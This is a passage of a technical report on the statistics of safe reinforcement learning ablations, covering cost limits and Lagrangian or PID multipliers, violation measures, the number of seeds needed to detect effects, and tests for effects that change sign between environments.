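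A reversal can occur if the setting also has some benefit of its own. It might, for example, damp the multiplier's oscillations and so make learning steadier. If this adds $b$ points of return, the total effect is

$$\Delta R \approx b - s\,\delta.$$

The setting helps where the slope is less than $b/\delta$ and hurts where it is greater. With $b = 1.5$ and $\delta = 5$, an environment with a flat frontier, like Circle, would gain 1.5 points, and one with a slope of 1, like Goal, would lose 3.5. Both effects would be real, but their average, a loss of 1 point, would not describe either environment.

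A tighter setting can also help in one environment and hurt in another, depending on whether the base configuration already meets the cost limit. If the base exceeds the limit, the tighter setting may make the policy acceptable, but if the base is already feasible, it can only reduce return.

If this explanation is right, the results should show three patterns that we would not expect from noise alone. Cost should fall in every environment, including those where return rises. Return should fall most where the frontier, measured in a separate set of runs, is steepest. Within one environment, moving the limit from a flat part of the frontier to a steep part should make the effect on return more negative. If the signs of the effects are unrelated to the slopes, this mechanism probably doesn't explain them. Even a good match in three environments is weak evidence, because three signs can easily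 line up by chance. These checks also don't replace a proper test of the reversal itself.

Yun and colleagues provide a partial example, in which the trade-off between safety and tracking differs in size between environments but does not reverse. They trained SAC with a low and a high penalty for unsafe behaviour, using ten seeds for each. In a lane-keeping environment, the high penalty increased the share of safe episodes from 1.8% to 100% but roughly doubled the typical tracking error, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. In their quadrotor environment, it increased the share from 47.3% to 99.9%, while the tracking error rose only from 1.00 to 1.14 metres, with widely overlapping intervals. The high penalty seems to have worsened tracking much more in the lane-keeping environment.

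### Which update rule wins

In Spoor and colleagues' comparison, the better update rule depended on both the environment and the cost limit. If we count only averages that met the cost limit, the gradient update beat PID in all four navigation environments at a limit of 10. At a limit of 25, PID won in three of them, and neither rule met the limit in Goal. In the velocity environments, each rule won twice at each limit, but the winner in Hopper and Ant changed between limits.

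The costs explain much of the navigation result. At a limit of 10, PID had a *higher* return than the gradient update in Goal, Button and Push, and lost because its cost was too high. These are the results for Goal, as means and standard deviations over ten seeds:

| Update and limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, limit 10 | 6.6 ± 3.1 | 9.1 ± 2.5 |
| PID, limit 10 | 22.3 ± 1.6 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
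| Gradient, limit 25 | 22.8 ± 1.9 | 25.5 ± 0.6 |

PID agents with a limit of 10 reached almost the same return and cost as gradient agents with a limit of 25. PID's 15.7-point advantage has a standard error of about 1.1, so it is far too large to be noise, but almost all of it is movement along the frontier between return and cost. The PID controller failed to enforce the limit. Its gains may have been too small to raise the multiplier to the roughly 4.7 that the Goal environment needed at this limit. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ at 0.0001 and $K_D$ at zero, so their results are weak evidence of how well a tuned PID update would do.

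Several other changes of winner are doubtful. In Push at a limit of 10, PID averaged a cost of 10.7, with a standard error of about 0.7, so it may or may not be feasible. In Ant at a limit of 400, the gradient update's return was 2,727 with a standard deviation of 1,055, while PID's was 2,204 with a standard deviation of 4,392. The difference of 523 has a standard error of about 1,430, so ten seeds are far too few to tell which method has the higher return here, though they are enough for some of the other comparisons.

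Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each environment at two or more limits, including one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter. For Goal, they suggest 15 and 40. This also helps with ablations, because a sweep at a single limit measures a setting's effect at only one point on the frontier.

### What an adaptive multiplier holds constant

Tomilin and colleagues conclude from their sweeps that cost is "largely insensitive" to the hyperparameters. On Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS are nearly always within about 1.5 of the limit. The two clearest exceptions both involve PPOPID, which has a cost of 28.3 on Point Goal with a proportional gain of 1, and 21.1 on Point Push without the entropy bonus (a reward for keeping actions varied).

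In methods with an adaptive multiplier, the final cost is partly fixed by design. When the constraint is binding, the gradient update stops changing the multiplier only once the cost equals the limit, for any positive step size. Changing the step size affects how the agent reaches the limit and how quickly, but any run that converges ends up there.

The steady costs show that the controllers mostly worked, which wasn't guaranteed, since PID missed the limit in the Goal results above. A user can change these settings without much danger of a large average violation. But the settings could still affect safety, because the violations during training and the spread between runs could both change while the average stays at 25.

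Tomilin and colleagues measure violations during training with a quantity they call cumulative violation. If $C(t)$ is the cost after $t$ steps of a training run lasting $T$ steps, it is

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt.$$

Cumulative violation is the average excess over the cost limit, as a fraction of the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and one run has a cost of 25 throughout while another spends half its time at 15 and half at 35. Both average 25, but the steady run has a cumulative violation of 0 and the other has 0.2, because time spent under the limit doesn't cancel out time spent over it. For the same reason, researchers should calculate cumulative violation for each run before averaging over seeds. If two runs have costs of 5 and 45 at the same moment, their average is 25, which hides the second run's violation.

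In the main CRAX results at the easiest level, PPOPID had a lower cumulative violation than PPOLag in every environment where either violated the limit. The two had similar final results, so a table of final averages would not show this difference. In Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot during training was more than the budget of 25, yet its final policy was feasible.

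These comparisons are between methods at their base configurations. The hyperparameter sweeps report only returns and costs, so they could miss the main effect of the PID gains, which is to damp the overshoot.

The final policies of individual runs may also violate the limit even when the average cost doesn't. In the Circle environment with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues report an average cost of 23.4 for PID, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If costs are roughly normally distributed, about 40% of training runs exceed the limit. The gradient update has an average of 19.9 and a standard deviation of 7.7, so about a quarter of its runs exceed it. A controller that keeps the average cost exactly at the limit will leave about half of its runs above it.

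Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit to allow for this variation between runs. The loss in return again depends on how steeply return falls as the limit tightens. In Button, PID's costs at a limit of 25 had a standard deviation of 8.4, so the average would have to come down to about 14 for 90% of runs to stay below 25. That could greatly reduce return, as the gradient update's return in Button fell from 5.6 to 0.5 when the limit went from 25 to 10.

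PPOSauté has no multiplier that pulls its cost towards the limit. Changing its budget discount moves the cost on Point Goal from 99.8 to 0.2, and none of the nine cells in the table at the start of this section has a cost near 25. The cost insensitivity in CRAX therefore depends on the method and can't be assumed for safe reinforcement learning in general. P3O, whose penalty weight also responds to violations, is an intermediate case, with costs close to the limit on Point Goal but as high as 49.8 in one configuration on Reacher Reach.

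### Limits that do not bind

At the easiest level of CRAX, the cost limit doesn't bind in two environments. In Humanoid Height, where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 20.2. In Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping on hazards, PPO's cost is 15.0. Tomilin and colleagues found that no method exceeded the limit in either environment at any point in training.

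PPOLag's multiplier starts at zero in CRAX and stays there as long as the cost is below the limit. If the multiplier never leaves zero, making its step size ten times larger has no effect. If a researcher swept the step size in these two environments, any differences between step sizes would be noise, and flat results would not show that the step size is safe to ignore elsewhere.

PPOLag should learn much as PPO does when its multiplier is zero, but on Humanoid Height PPO's return is 5,230 and PPOLag's is 2,793, with ten seeds each. Differences between seeds may account for much of the gap, although individual batches of experience with costs above the limit could also have raised the multiplier for a while. Either way, the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much return PPOLag gives up to stay within the cost limit.

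To check whether a limit binds, the researcher can train an unconstrained agent and compare its cost with the limit. In the three environments in the CRAX sweeps, PPO's cost is well above the limit, at 100.4 on Point Goal, 227.7 on Point Push and 84.8 on Reacher Reach. Where a limit doesn't bind, the researcher can lower it or choose a harder version of the environment, such as the hardest level of Walker Pathway, where PPO's cost is 36.7.

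A cost limit may bind without lowering return. On Point Goal, FOCOPS has about a quarter of PPO's cost (25.1 against 100.4) and a slightly higher return. The frontier appears to be nearly flat around a limit of 25, so settings that make an agent slightly more or less cautious have little effect on return. This may be one reason why returns on Point Goal hardly change in the sweeps. The result might be different at a lower limit, since PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward, has a cost of 10.2 on Point Goal and a return of only 27.1.

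### Rare violations

For some applications the average cost matters less than the chance of a serious failure, and the failures may be so rare that an experiment contains none. This doesn't mean that the probability is zero. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

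$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, often called the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It works well for large $n$ and badly for very small $n$:

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for testing a finished policy without access to its internals. They trained agents with an average cost limit of 25, then counted the episodes in which the cost exceeded 100. In a velocity environment with a four-legged robot, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, had none in 10,000 episodes. Their upper bound on the failure probability was 0.04%. This is slightly higher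 than the rule of three gives, because they corrected for testing under several noise levels.

This bound applies to one trained policy, because each algorithm was trained with a single seed. That suits the study's purpose, which is to help a buyer decide whether to accept a particular policy. The Lagrangian version of PPO, with the same limit and multiplier settings, exceeded 100 in 79.7% of its episodes in that environment, but one seed per algorithm isn't enough to establish which training method is safer.

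An ablation has to count training runs as trials, which gives much weaker bounds than counting episodes. If all three seeds in a cell produce safe policies, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is 63%. The high-penalty version of SAC tested by Yun and colleagues was safe in all 10,000 lane-keeping episodes, but those episodes came from only ten trained policies. Even if all ten are perfectly safe, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is 26%.

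Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, count outcomes by seed. When none of their 50 seeds shows a given behaviour, they report a 95% interval of 0% to 7.1% for the chance that a new seed will show it. (The upper end is higher than the 5.8% in the table because theirs is a two-sided interval, calculated with a different formula.)

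They also report the share of all episodes, which can be quite different from the share of seeds. In their traffic-signal environment, a certain pattern of lights causes lasting congestion. One method's final policies triggered this congestion in 41.3% of test episodes, but only 24% of its seeds triggered it in most of their episodes by the end of training. A researcher who wants to know how often the method produces a bad controller needs the share of seeds, because the share of episodes measures how often congestion occurs across all the controllers.

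## How small a difference a given number of seeds can show

With three seeds per cell, an ablation can show little about rare failures, and it is also limited in what it can show about average return and cost. The more these averages vary between seeds, the larger a difference must be for the ablation to detect it. A reader who roughly knows that spread can work out which differences the experiment could have detected before looking at any results.

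### The interval on a difference

Suppose each of two settings has $n$ seeds, and single runs of either setting have a standard deviation of $s$. Each mean then has a variance of $s^2/n$. The variances of independent means add, so the difference between the two means has a variance of $2s^2/n$ and a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends $t \times \text{SE}$ on either side of the observed difference. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $2(n-1)$ degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in estimating $s$ from a few runs. The interval extends $2.27s$ on either side with three seeds per setting ($t = 2.78$) and $0.94s$ with ten ($t = 2.10$).

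This assumes both settings have the same spread. When they don't, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which uses each setting's own standard deviation and adjusts the degrees of freedom. When the spreads are similar, authors can estimate $s$ from all the cells in the same environment instead of two. Five cells of three seeds give ten degrees of freedom, which lowers the multiplier to 2.23 and shortens every interval by a fifth without new training runs.

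The same standard error gives the number of seeds needed to detect a true difference $\delta$. In large samples, a result is significant at the 5% level when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to pass that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $\delta = 2.8\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

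$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ seeds per setting.}$$

With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about a hundred seeds per setting. *What Broke & Why* points out that almost nobody runs that many. Testing many settings requires still more seeds. Colas and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the 16 in the formula becomes about 30.

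The formula treats $s$ as known, so it gives slightly too few seeds when the answer is below about ten. It also requires more seeds than it takes to shrink the confidence interval's half-width to the size of the true difference, because a difference of that size would be significant only about half the time.

### The CRAX seed study

These formulas require a value for $s$. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight baseline methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight environments, then measured how the 95% confidence interval around the final mean narrows as seeds are added. Averaged over environments, the interval's half-width fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

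One environment, Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot walks while keeping certain feet off the ground, raises the two-seed average considerably. Its half-width with two seeds was 382% of the mean. If the average weights all eight environments equally, the other seven average only about 48%.

With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% in Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% in Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. If these are t-intervals, the half-width is $2.26s/\sqrt{10}$, or $0.72s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds. That puts $s$ at about 7% of the mean in the easy environments and 42% in the hard ones. Between three and five seeds, the half-width fell from 40% to 22%, a reduction of 45%. This is closer to the 50% expected of t-intervals with a constant $s$ than to the 23% expected of intervals with a fixed multiplier of 1.96.

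The table shows what those two standard deviations mean for an ablation. All entries are percentages of the mean:

| Seeds per setting | 95% half-width, easy | 95% half-width, hard | Difference detected 80% of the time, easy | Difference detected 80% of the time, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 95 | 21 | 129 |
| 5 | 10 | 61 | 14 | 85 |
| 10 | 7 | 39 | 9 | 56 |
| 20 | 4 | 27 | 6 | 38 |

In a hard environment, a three-seed ablation has about a 40% chance of missing a setting that doubles the return. Detecting a 20% change there takes about 70 seeds per setting. In an easy environment it takes about four; the formula gives two, but a t-test with so few seeds needs more. Running 70 seeds is more practical than it used to be. Tomilin and colleagues report training PPO for 500 million steps on Reacher Reach in 13 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 70 seeds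 for each of two settings would take about 30 hours.

Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five seeds as small on most tasks. Each additional seed does add little, but going from five to ten shortens a t-interval by about 42% if the spread stays the same. Whether that is worth the extra runs depends on the size of the effect the researcher wants to find.

These percentages are rough guides because each averages over eight methods and over both return and cost. They may not hold for a particular method's return. Costs can be much noisier than returns in relative terms, especially when the average cost is close to zero. The estimate for hard environments may also be too low. Tomilin and colleagues report intervals of about 30% in the hardest environments even with 20 seeds, which implies a standard deviation of 64% rather than 42%. Detecting a 20% change would then take more than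 160 seeds per setting.

### Estimating the noise from repeats

A reader can also estimate $s$ for return alone from the repeated base configurations described earlier. The second CRAX sweep averages three seeds and the main results average ten, so if nothing else differs, the difference between the two means has variance $s^2(1/3 + 1/10)$.

On Point Goal, the five methods' repeats differ by 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.0 and 0.7. The root mean square of these differences is 0.58, so $s$ is about 0.9 points, or less than 3% of the mean. With three seeds per setting, the 95% interval for a difference is about ±2 points.

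On Point Push, four methods' repeats differ by 5.5, 3.6, 0.2 and 11.5 points, which gives an $s$ of about 10 points. This leaves out PPOSauté, whose two results may come from different configurations. The interval on a difference is then about ±23 points. For the PPOPID gains that seemed to do worse at a middle value, the effects were 9 to 17 points, which is too small for the sweep to show whether the dip is real. PPOLag's returns of 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7 for its three multiplier step sizes are also compatible with no effect.

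Two other trends on Point Push are large enough to stand out. One is the 34.5-point drop in return, described earlier, as P3O's penalty grows faster. The other is a drop from 71.2 to 36.0 as the weight that keeps successive FOCOPS policies close together rises. These rows stand out partly because they have the largest of the many differences in the table, so they would be good ones to repeat with new seeds.

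The same estimate doesn't work for Reacher Reach, where the two sets of results may use different measurement protocols.

Some effects are visible without much calculation. In the first sweep, lowering PPOLag's clip raised its return in all three environments:

| PPOLag clip | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (base) | 33.9 | 25.3 | 38.0 |
| 0.2 | 36.2 | 74.7 | 70.4 |
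| 0.1 | 37.2 | 81.2 | 108.7 |

The 56-point gain on Point Push is more than twice the half-width of the interval. Even the 3.3-point gain on Point Goal is outside its interval of about 2 points, though it would be well inside the 16% suggested by the seed study's average over return and cost.

The consistency of the pattern is further evidence of an effect. The returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all rise from each clip setting to the next in all three environments. If the clip had no effect, three means would be in increasing order one time in six, so PPOLag's three rows would all increase about once in 216 times. An ablation with only three seeds can therefore give convincing evidence of a large effect, but it can't resolve smaller ones, including most of those in the sweep of safety settings.

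### Runs that fail outright

These calculations work best when returns are roughly normally distributed. In reinforcement learning, returns often have two peaks instead, because some runs learn the task and others fail completely.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* reports 250 runs of DQN, a standard algorithm for tasks with discrete actions, on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All runs used the same default hyperparameters. About 70% had returns around 20, and the other 30% had returns around 250. The mean is therefore about 89, but hardly any run had a return near that.

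With three seeds, the cell's mean depends mainly on how many of the runs succeed:

| Successful runs out of 3 | Probability | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 20 |
| 1 | 44% | 97 |
| 2 | 19% | 173 |
| 3 | 3% | 250 |

Two cells with identical settings and three runs each would differ by at least 77 points about 65% of the time. Error bars often understate this variation. In 37% of cells, all three runs land in the same peak of the distribution, so the confidence interval is narrow and misses the true mean. A nominal 95% interval would therefore capture the mean only about 63% of the time.

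This may explain a result in the CRAX seed study. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar returns. If returns were normally distributed, a single method's interval would be narrower with three seeds only about 3 or 4% of the time. But if one run in ten fails, the first three runs all succeed 73% of the time, and the failures appear only with more seeds. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals in the hardest environments to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

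The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scores are often skewed and heavy-tailed, and that bootstrap intervals are often more robust. A researcher makes one by repeatedly resampling the observed runs with replacement and calculating the mean each time. But the resamples can't include a kind of run that the experiment never produced. With three seeds, the usual 95% bootstrap interval runs from the worst result to the best, because one resample in 27 contains only the worst run and another contains only the best. Even for a symmetric distribution with one peak, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

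A hyperparameter may change how often runs fail without changing how well the successful ones perform. In the benchmark experiments, DQN's returns on Puddle World, a navigation task, clustered around −600 and −200. Smaller step sizes put more runs in the better cluster but did not change that cluster's typical return. On Cartpole, one step size gave the highest mean return, a smaller one gave the best individual runs, and a larger one gave the best worst-case return.

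An ablation like this should report each seed's return and the number of failed runs. Even then, distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 30% one takes about 60 seeds per setting.

If fewer runs fail, later comparisons need fewer seeds to show the same difference. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, studied an agent that learns to control simulated robots from images. They chose five tasks with high variance and ran 40 seeds on each. On a walking task, a few runs failed early and most of those never recovered, while the other runs varied relatively little. Pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first experiences had almost uncorrelated scores, so unlucky initial weights did not explain the failures.

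The failed runs had instead become stuck choosing extreme actions, where the learning signal was close to zero. Rescaling the network's internal activations helped prevent this and, together with other changes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. Since the number of seeds needed is proportional to $s^2$, detecting a difference of the same size then takes about one-ninth as many seeds.

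### Significant results with the wrong size or sign

Low power causes researchers to miss real effects and to overestimate the ones they find, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating two quantities for noisy experiments. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The Type M (magnitude) error, or exaggeration ratio, is the factor by which a significant estimate is likely to overstate the true effect. Both calculations require a plausible value for the true effect.

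Suppose a setting truly raises return by 20% in a hard CRAX environment, where single runs have a standard deviation of 42%. With three seeds per setting and normally distributed returns, a t-test would find a significant effect in only about 7% of experiments. In those experiments, the estimated change would average about 70%, or 3.5 times the true effect. About one in ten would have the wrong sign, making a helpful setting look seriously harmful. In an easy environment, the same test would detect the change about three quarters of the time, with little exaggeration and almost no chance of a wrong sign.

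Most ablation tables don't include significance tests, and readers look at which number is higher. In the hard environment, the observed difference has the wrong sign in 28% of experiments. In a sweep over three such environments, each with the same true gain of 20%, the signs would be mixed about 60% of the time, even though the setting helps equally in all three.

A gain measured with only a few seeds can shrink when more are run. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained walking robots alongside a recovery controller, which takes over when the robot is about to lose its balance. In one ablation on HalfCheetah, they replaced a learned estimate of future reward with an exact calculation. With five seeds per variant, the return rose from 1,982 to 3,870. The 95% interval for the gain, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 600 to 3,200.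 But with ten seeds, the improved variant averaged 2,608, which would reduce the gain over the original 1,982 from 1,888 to 626. Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gain depends on the batch of seeds.

Ten seeds don't guarantee a stable result. Two batches of ten runs of the full method on HalfCheetah averaged 3,855 and 4,770, even though they used the same configuration. A Welch test comparing the batches gives a p-value of about 0.02. The gap could be due to chance or to an unrecorded difference between the batches.

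Their safety results are even noisier. In the second batch, the robot fell an average of 33 times during training, with a standard deviation of 32. When the standard deviation is as large as the mean, detecting a setting that halves the number of falls takes about 64 seeds per setting, or about 40 if it also halves the standard deviation.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two quantities don't help researchers design studies or interpret results properly. It recommends testing whether the effect exceeds some minimum size, while controlling the false positive rate. This suits an ablation well, since few people would retune a robot for an effect barely above zero. Gelman and Carlin's calculation is still a useful warning for readers of published tables, most of which come without any such test. (Showing that an effect is *smaller* than some minimum takes its own sample-size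 calculation, which comes with claims of insensitivity.)

### How often small experiments reach the wrong conclusion

According to Colas and colleagues, the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed in 2017 all used five seeds or fewer, as did Henderson and colleagues' own paper. Colas and colleagues proposed the power calculations described earlier as a remedy. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended interval estimates and the interquartile mean for experiments limited to a few runs, according to *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026). The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme runs affect it less. This can be a drawback in safety research, because if fewer than a quarter of runs fail, the interquartile mean may leave out all of the failures.

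The researchers behind *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* measured how often small experiments go wrong. They ran four algorithms on six simple control tasks, with 250 runs for every hyperparameter setting, and treated the resulting ranking of the algorithms as the truth. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing a much smaller number of runs at random from this collection. Each simulated paper tuned the algorithms separately for each environment and ranked them. These are the percentages of papers that got the ranking wrong:

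| Runs | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With three runs, the error rate ranges from 7% to 54%. A result's reliability depends on the gaps between the algorithms as well as the number of seeds. Cartpole has the lowest error rates even though DQN's returns there have two widely separated peaks.

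These rates don't apply directly to an ablation. They depend on ranking four algorithms correctly, which is harder than comparing two settings. Each algorithm's hyperparameters were also chosen from the same small number of runs, so noise could affect both the choice and the score. An ablation has a similar problem if it picks the best of several settings in each environment.

Reveron-Fonseca separated training noise from evaluation noise. He trained two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, to find a ball in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each. He measured how much their success rates varied between seeds and how much they changed when he evaluated the same trained agent again. The standard deviation between seeds was between 8 and 9 percentage points for both kinds of agent.

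From these measurements, he calculated that it would take 3 seeds per agent to detect a 20-point difference in success, 11 to detect a 10-point difference, and 43 to detect a 5-point difference. The formula $16(s/\delta)^2$ gives nearly the same numbers, although his test compared the agents seed by seed. Evaluating every agent three times instead of once would only reduce the 43 seeds to 36, because most of the variation came from training.

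If he scored each run only as having learned the task or not, he would need 93 seeds instead of 11 for a 10-point difference in the share of runs that succeed. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no score, and the score changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory when he evaluated the same saved policies again. With this score, evaluating each run three times would cut the requirement to 46 seeds. Safe reinforcement learning papers that classify each run as safe or unsafe could face the same problem when many runs have costs close to the limit.

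## Testing whether an effect changes sign between environments

When a setting raises return in one environment and lowers it in another, its effect may really change sign, or noise may have produced one of the signs. Telling these apart takes more evidence than readers often expect, because small ablations usually produce mixed signs even when the true effect doesn't change sign.

### Mixed signs by chance

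Suppose a setting has no effect in any of $k$ independent environments. Each estimated effect is then equally likely to be positive or negative. All of them are positive with probability $2^{-k}$ and all negative with the same probability, so the chance of mixed signs is

$$1 - 2\cdot 2^{-k} = 1 - 2^{1-k}.$$

A true effect makes mixed signs rarer, but they can still be common. If the true effect is positive everywhere and equal to one standard error, each estimate has a 16% chance of coming out negative. These are the chances of seeing mixed signs:

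| Environments | No effect | Same effect everywhere, one standard error | Same effect everywhere, two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 7% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 50% | 9% |
| 8 | 99% | 75% | 17% |

An effect the size of one standard error can be large. With three seeds per setting in one of the hard CRAX environments, one standard error is about 34% of the mean return.

The second CRAX sweep has nine hyperparameter rows. In five of them, going from the lowest value to the highest changes the return in the same direction in all three environments. The other four are mixed, but chance alone would produce about seven mixed rows. Mixed rows are therefore to be expected, and it is the consistent rows that suggest real effects. These include both of PPOSauté's settings, which have very large effects.

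### Significant in one environment but not in another

Finding a significant effect in one environment but not in another doesn't show that the effect depends on the environment, though researchers who test each environment separately often conclude that it does. Andrew Gelman explains the mistake in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), using an example where the estimated effects are 25 in one experiment and 10 in another, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is significant (p = 0.012) and the second isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2+10^2} \approx 14.1$, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

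Estimates with very different p-values can still be compatible. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If these estimates came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its standard error.

A recent safe reinforcement learning paper has a comparison of this kind. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained agents to drive in a simulator called MetaDrive, where both the traffic density and the map size increase from Easy to Medium to Hard. They compared PPOLag with a version that also used scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the limit:

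| Setting | Seeds per method | PPOLag | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The improvement on Hard is significant and the change on Medium isn't. If we estimate the standard errors from the interval widths, the two effects differ by 14.2 points with a standard error of about 7.5, which gives a p-value of 0.06. So there is some evidence that CLIP helps more on Hard than on Medium, but it is weaker than the two separate results suggest.

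An ablation can't show that an effect is present in one environment and absent in another because, as Hudson and Shojaie (2020) point out in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, data can't establish that an effect is exactly zero. They suggest testing whether one effect is at least some chosen multiple of the other, such as five times as large.

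### Comparing the effects directly

With two environments, the researcher can test the difference between the effects. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the estimated effects, with standard errors $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}}.$$

This test needs a lot of data. When the standard errors are equal, the difference between two effects has twice the standard error of their average, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many seeds as detecting the average effect. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of environments. Eight environments make 28 pairs, so a researcher who reports only the most striking pair has in effect run 28 tests.

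Cochran's $Q$ avoids this by testing all the environments at once. It adds up the squared distances between the effects and their weighted average $\hat D$:

$$\hat D = \frac{\sum_i D_i/\text{SE}_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\text{SE}_i^2}, \qquad Q = \sum_i \frac{(D_i - \hat D)^2}{\text{SE}_i^2}.$$

If the true effects are equal, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 5.99 in 5% of experiments with three environments and 7.81 in 5% of those with four. A reader can calculate $Q$ without the individual runs, as *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* does for medical trials using published estimates and confidence intervals.

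In the invented ablation at the start of this report, raising the gain from 1 to 10 changed the return by 3, −4 and 1 points in the three environments. Each effect had a standard error of about 4.1, or 16.7 when squared. The average effect is zero, so $Q = (9 + 16 + 1)/16.7 \approx 1.6$, with a p-value of 0.46. The table therefore gives no reason to think that the effects differ.

The between-environment variance, $\tau^2$, measures how much the true effects vary. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) estimates it by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed effects. In the invented ablation, this gives 13 − 16.7, which is negative, so the estimate is set to zero. Noise could therefore account for all of the observed variation, though the true effects may still differ.

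Both methods have low power when there are few environments. Suppose the true effects are normally distributed across environments, with a standard deviation $\tau$ equal to the standard error of each estimate. $Q$ would detect this variation only 22% of the time with three environments and 27% with four. For 80% power with three environments, $\tau$ would have to be 3.5 times the standard error.

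More seeds would help with that, but not with estimating $\tau$ from so few environments. Even with perfectly measured effects from three environments, the 95% interval for $\tau$ would run from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With four environments, the upper end would still be nearly four times the estimate.

### The Gail–Simon test

A large $Q$ shows that effects differ, but they could all have the same sign. To establish a reversal, the data must rule out both the possibility that no true effect is negative and the possibility that none is positive. Gail and Simon published the standard test for this in 1985, for use in clinical trials. It adds up the evidence for each sign separately and takes the smaller total:

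$$Q^+ = \sum_{D_i>0} \frac{D_i^2}{\text{SE}_i^2}, \qquad Q^- = \sum_{D_i<0} \frac{D_i^2}{\text{SE}_i^2}, \qquad T = \min(Q^+, Q^-).$$

Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, provides code that calculates the p-value as

$$p = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \binom{k-1}{j}\, 2^{-(k-1)}\, P(\chi^2_j > T),$$

where $\chi^2_j$ is a chi-squared variable with $j$ degrees of freedom. Solving this for a p-value of 0.05 gives these critical values:

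| Environments | Critical value of $T$ | Standard errors needed if only one effect has the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 4.23 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 2.55 |

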